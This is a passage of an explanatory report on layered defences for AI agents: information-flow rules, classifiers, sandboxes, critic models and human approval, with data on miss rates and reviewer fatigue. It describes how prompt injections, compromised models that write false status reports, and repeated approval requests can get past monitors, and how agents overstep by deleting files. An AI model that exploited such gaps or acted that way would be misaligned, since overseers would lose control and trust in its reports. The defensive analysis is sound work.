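The rules work best for tasks that do not depend on untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or vote on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attacks succeeded. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. But these tasks rarely conflict with the rules, because an agent does not need to read other people's comments to post one that its user has dictated.

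Prudentia also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, it cost about 4–6 cents per task, compared with 0.4–1.1 cents for the basic agent with the same rules. An approval that takes 30 seconds for an employee who costs $30 an hour costs 25 cents, so the extra computing pays for itself if it saves about one approval every six tasks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the computing cost.

Anthropic reports a similar benefit from a simpler rule in a real product. It gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. The agent could then do most of its work without asking, so permission requests fell by 84%.

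Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop attacks, which is optimistic given how readily Claude Code's users accepted requests. More importantly, they acknowledge that information-flow rules can replace human approval only as a defence against attackers. The rules do not detect misunderstood requests, so an agent that asked for approval only when a rule required it could misread "tidy" and delete the invoices without opening them or asking the clerk.

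## How deployed systems combine rules, detection and human approval

An information-flow rule can stop an agent from sending a company's ledger outside the company but may still let it delete invoices. A classifier might block the deletion, but it will sometimes miss one. Companies that run agents therefore combine several kinds of control, usually with a person approving some actions.

### How Anthropic divides the work

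Anthropic plans for three sources of harm: a user who asks for something dangerous, a model that does something nobody asked for, and an outside attacker. It places defences in the environment where the agent runs, in the model, and around the external content the agent reads.

Environment limits, such as sandboxes and network rules, set hard boundaries on what an agent can do. Training, system prompts and classifiers work at the model layer and only change how often harmful actions happen. Defences around external content include both kinds. For example, scanning a web page for injected instructions may miss some of them, while a read-only database account is a fixed limit that prevents the agent from changing data through that account.

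The mix of controls differs between products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container cannot reach the user's own files. It provides most of the protection, and the user doesn't have to judge any commands.

Claude Code works on a developer's own machine and needs access to the files, the shell and often the network. Users can turn on a sandbox, but a process outside it decides whether each command runs inside. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic sets firmer limits in its own cloud, where each Claude Code session gets its own virtual machine, the real GitHub credential stays outside that machine, and the agent can push changes only to the current branch.

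Claude Cowork's users are office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, so its virtual machine contains only the folders they select. They can make each folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. The last setting would suit a clerk's invoices. Anthropic's principle is that isolation should be stronger where users are less able to check what the agent is about to do.

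One layer of control can also interfere with another. The virtual machine that contains Cowork's agent also prevents endpoint security software on the user's computer from monitoring what happens inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anthropic has also moved locally installed tools out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit inside it, so the virtual machine no longer limits what those tools can do.

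### How other providers divide it

Rittenhouse, Johnson and their co-authors add human approval to their default-deny policy engine. According to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance, a person must approve high-impact actions however confident the system is, while low-impact actions run without approval when confidence is high. They also advise against giving one component all three of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent that lacks any one of these is much less useful to a data thief. They recommend keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access.

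AWS has a commercial interest in this design. It sells a gateway that authorises each tool call, and the SANS Institute lists AWS as the sponsor of the conference session on this subject. The design may still be sound, but the guidance includes no measurements of how well the combination of controls works.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for a Chrome agent that reads and acts on web pages. A planning model proposes actions, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, can veto them. The critic receives only information about the proposed action, not the page's content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly.

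Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. A model first decides which sites the task requires, again without reading untrusted pages, and the browser then enforces that list as a fixed limit. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, although the first release tracked only the second. If the clerk's task needed a webmail site, the browser would let the agent type there and would not use the site list to stop it from addressing a message to a stranger.

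Other checks in Chrome follow fixed rules. The browser restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data. It also asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission, because a model has to recognise when it is about to take one of these actions. He gives no error rates for any layer.

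Microsoft (2025) combines hardened prompts, spotlighting and injection detectors with user consent and fixed blocks. The blocks cover only the methods of stealing data that Microsoft knows about.

The table separates the layers that can refuse an action from those that only make the agent less likely to propose a harmful one.

| Design | Refuses whenever a fixed limit applies | Refuses when a model, score or person objects | Only lowers the likelihood |
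|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Deny rules; the sandbox, when it is on | Auto mode's classifier; the user in manual mode | Training; system prompt; warnings about suspicious text |
| AWS and SANS guidance | Default-deny policy engine | Human checkpoints; circuit breakers | System prompt |
| Chrome | Check on web addresses; site limits, once a model has set them | Critic; injection classifier; user confirmations | Spotlighting; training on known attacks |
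| Microsoft | Blocks on known data-theft methods | User consent | Hardened prompts; spotlighting; injection detectors |

### When a second control helps

Suppose two controls each miss 100 out of 1,000 harmful actions, and either can block an action. If they miss independently, the second control also misses a tenth of the 100 actions that get past the first. Only ten get through, so the combined miss rate is the product of the two:

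10% × 10% = 1%

Now suppose that 80 of the 1,000 actions look harmless to both controls. Each misses those 80 and another 20 at random from the remaining 920. The two sets of 20 hardly ever overlap, so about 80 harmful actions get through. In general, if both controls miss a share *s* of harmful actions and otherwise miss independently,

combined miss rate = *s* + (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *s*)(*m*<sub>2</sub> − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

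where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their separate miss rates. With *s* at 8%, the second control lowers the miss rate only from 10% to about 8%. A company that multiplied the two rates would expect 1%.

Controls are likely to miss the same problems if they receive the same information or come from the same model family. Anthropic says auto mode's classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and the agent it checks is also a Claude model. If one interprets "tidy" as permission to delete, the other may too. Chrome's planner and critic are both built on Gemini. Withholding the page from the critic means that an injection that fools the planner can't reach the critic in the same form. But both models still have to interpret the user's request, so they may misread a vague one in the same way.

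A rule and a classifier usually fail for different reasons. A rule against outside mail stops the ledger from being emailed out, however the attacker words the invoice. A classifier may flag a suspicious message to an address that the rule allows. Neither prevents a harm that depends on something they can't check, such as whether the clerk still wanted the invoices.

Extra layers also block more legitimate work. If two controls wrongly block 2% and 3% of harmless actions, and do so independently, together they block

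1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%

### What the layers added in one simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues measured some of these effects in a simulation by adding other defences to their strictest monitor. In the results below, the attacker makes a single attempt, adapts over 25 attempts, or has fully compromised the model.

| Simulated defence | Harmless tasks completed | Single attempt succeeds | Adaptive attacker succeeds | Compromised model succeeds |
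|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest monitor | 98% | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Monitor, spotlighting and detector | 93% | 0.3% | 8% | 23% |
| Monitor, with human approval of severe actions | 97% | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Monitor, with approval also required for any change or message after untrusted input | 97% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Human approval without a monitor | 99% | 18% | 64% | 100% |

Spotlighting and the detector stopped almost all single-attempt attacks but made no difference to the worst case, and they lowered the task completion rate by about five percentage points. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that such defences reduce noise, while the monitor determines the maximum damage an attack can do.

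These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how a model behaves. The simulated compromised model ignores every prompt-based defence by definition, so adding one could not have improved its results. The assumed strength of the defences is also doubtful. When the researchers tested a prompt warning on a small real model, it obeyed injections in 20 of 144 trials without the warning and 18 of 144 with it, which is no detectable difference.

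The runs with real models are more favourable to layering. The few attacks that got past the strictest monitor all made the agent write a false status report. With spotlighting and the detector added, no attack succeeded on either the smaller or the larger model. The detector evidently caught what the monitor could not, though the attacks were not adapted to evade it. The larger model still completed every harmless task, but the smaller one completed only 44%, compared with 71% under the monitor alone, so the effect of layering on task completion can depend on the model.

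Human approval, tested with a simulated reviewer, helped only where it covered something the monitor did not. Requiring approval for severe actions added nothing to the strictest monitor, which already refused every severe action that the task did not authorise. Requiring approval for milder actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the compromised model's success rate from 23% to 9%, because the reviewer could notice a false report. This took 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

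### People miss dangerous actions too

Human approval is a control with its own error rate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that they were careless, because if only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

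Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
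|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that adding human review to auto mode would have lowered the share of commands missed from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, and the combined miss rate would have been 9.5%. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

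The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their response to dangerous commands. The test may also have favored auto mode, whose classifier compares actions with the user's requests. A command swapped in from outside is unlikely to fit the request, but when an agent oversteps on its own, its actions are usually related to the task. The study did not report how many safe commands the testers and auto mode each blocked, so it compares only how often they missed dangerous ones.

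Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells agents that can work alone for hours and approval prompts interrupt them. An independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing, but auto mode's lead is so large that these objections probably don't explain all of it.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, so neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

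### Why auto mode is a default and not a boundary

The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode catches most dangerous commands, which is an improvement for users who would have approved nearly all of them. Many users had already stopped checking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A sandbox would be safer, but Anthropic notes that users have to configure it for each new capability, and that tasks which need the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation.

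The August change did not apply to customers on the Enterprise plan, who had longer to review it. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, unless an organisation uses the settings for US health-privacy law or has chosen another mode.

Even so, Anthropic describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It decides whether a command runs, but an approved command can reach everything the agent can reach unless a sandbox or some other limit prevents it. If the classifier wrongly approves an upload of the ledger, nothing else in auto mode will stop the transfer. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

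Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Auto mode refuses an action if the classifier that checks it returns no verdict, so an outage blocks actions instead of letting them run unchecked.

### Limits on how often an agent may ask

Frequent approval requests weaken the control they are supposed to provide. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

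An attacker can exploit this by making the agent ask again and again. Even a reviewer who never tires and catches 90% of harmful requests would approve at least one of ten with a probability of 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Aljumaily and colleagues' simulated reviewer does tire:

chance of catching a harmful request = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *L* is the average number of approval requests per harmless task, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker plus earlier requests in the same episode. When *L* is 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones.

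Their remedy is an *approval budget*, a fixed rule that automatically rejects further approval requests once the agent has made a set number in one episode. When human approval was the only defence, a compromised model got a severe action through in every episode without a budget. It did so in 73% of episodes with a budget of four requests, 37% with two and 17% with one. The one-request budget reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

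The simulation probably overestimates how well people review requests. Its reviewer starts by catching 90% of harmful requests, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. At the testers' rate, 86% of harmful requests would succeed on the first attempt, and no budget above zero could prevent that. A budget helps only if the reviewer reads the few requests that remain.

Companies can also save reviewers' time by asking them about only the most severe actions, but this may make one layer of control depend on another. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this approach with a weaker monitor, relying on software that tracked untrusted data to send milder cases to a person. Severe actions remained rare while the tracking worked. When it failed completely, the compromised model got severe actions through in 7.7% of episodes, compared with 1.7% when people still reviewed a wider range of actions.

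### Dividing the invoice task

When deciding how to treat each action the clerk's agent might take, a company can consider whether the action is reversible, whether its limit is precise enough for a program to check, and how much harm wrongly blocking it would do. That harm determines how readily a classifier should flag the action.

Suppose that a wrong block costs *B* minutes, a missed harm costs *H* minutes, and the classifier estimates a probability *p* that the action is harmful. Blocking is cheaper on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means

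*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a clerk needs five minutes to move an invoice the agent put in the wrong subfolder, and a wrong block wastes one minute, the classifier should block the action only if harm is more than about 17% likely. A note telling finance that a supplier has new bank details might lead to a fraudulent payment that takes 100 hours to sort out. If wrongly blocking the note also wastes one minute, the classifier should hold it when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.02%.

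Here is one way to divide the work:

| Action | Treatment | Can it be undone? | Can a program check the limit? | Cost of a wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the ledger | Rule refuses | Not once the contents leave | Yes, the task never needs this file | None for this task |
| Send mail to anyone but finance | Rule refuses | No | Yes | The clerk sends the message personally |
| Delete a file permanently, or move one over another | Rule refuses | No | Yes | Little, since a recycle bin and new file names are available |
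| Send finance a total that differs from the accounting system | Rule holds it for the clerk | Only by a correction | Yes | A minute to check |
| Add a note to the message | Classifier screens it and sends doubtful notes to the clerk | No | No | A minute to check |
| Move invoices to the recycle bin | Clerk approves the whole batch | Yes, for 30 days | No, it depends on what the clerk wants | The files stay until the clerk removes them |
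| List, read or sort invoices in the folder | Logged only | Yes, from the log | Only the folder's boundary | The task stops |

The rules block mail to outsiders without an approval prompt, because a hurried clerk might approve it. This also blocks the clerk's genuine request to send invoices to the outside auditor. The clerk can send that message without the agent, or someone with authority over the data can allow the auditor's address for one task.

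A classifier is useful here because nobody can list every misleading note. If finance never needs a note, a fixed template would be better, since an attacker couldn't add one. If notes are useful, the company can use a very strict classifier. If it wrongly held 8.5% of harmless notes, the rate at which auto mode's fast stage flagged ordinary calls in March, a clerk who sends one note a week would have about four held each year. The same rate would be far too high for a coding agent that takes hundreds of actions a day.

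Moving invoices to the recycle bin is worth asking the clerk about because the answer is uncertain. In the earlier example, the clerk wants deletion 60% of the time, so the clerk is unlikely to start approving every request by habit. The gateway should write the question itself and include the number and names of the files, because an agent that has read an invoice containing malicious instructions might describe the action misleadingly. The gateway should allow one such question per session and refuse any further requests to move invoices to the bin, which leaves the folder untidy but does no harm.

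The agent can read and sort files without approval, but the log should record refused actions and where each file was before the agent moved it. The company should keep the log where the agent's file tools cannot reach it. A refused attempt to open the ledger should trigger an immediate alarm, since the agent never needs that file to total invoices. The security team can then find the invoice that prompted the attempt and check whether the same supplier sent it to other clerks.
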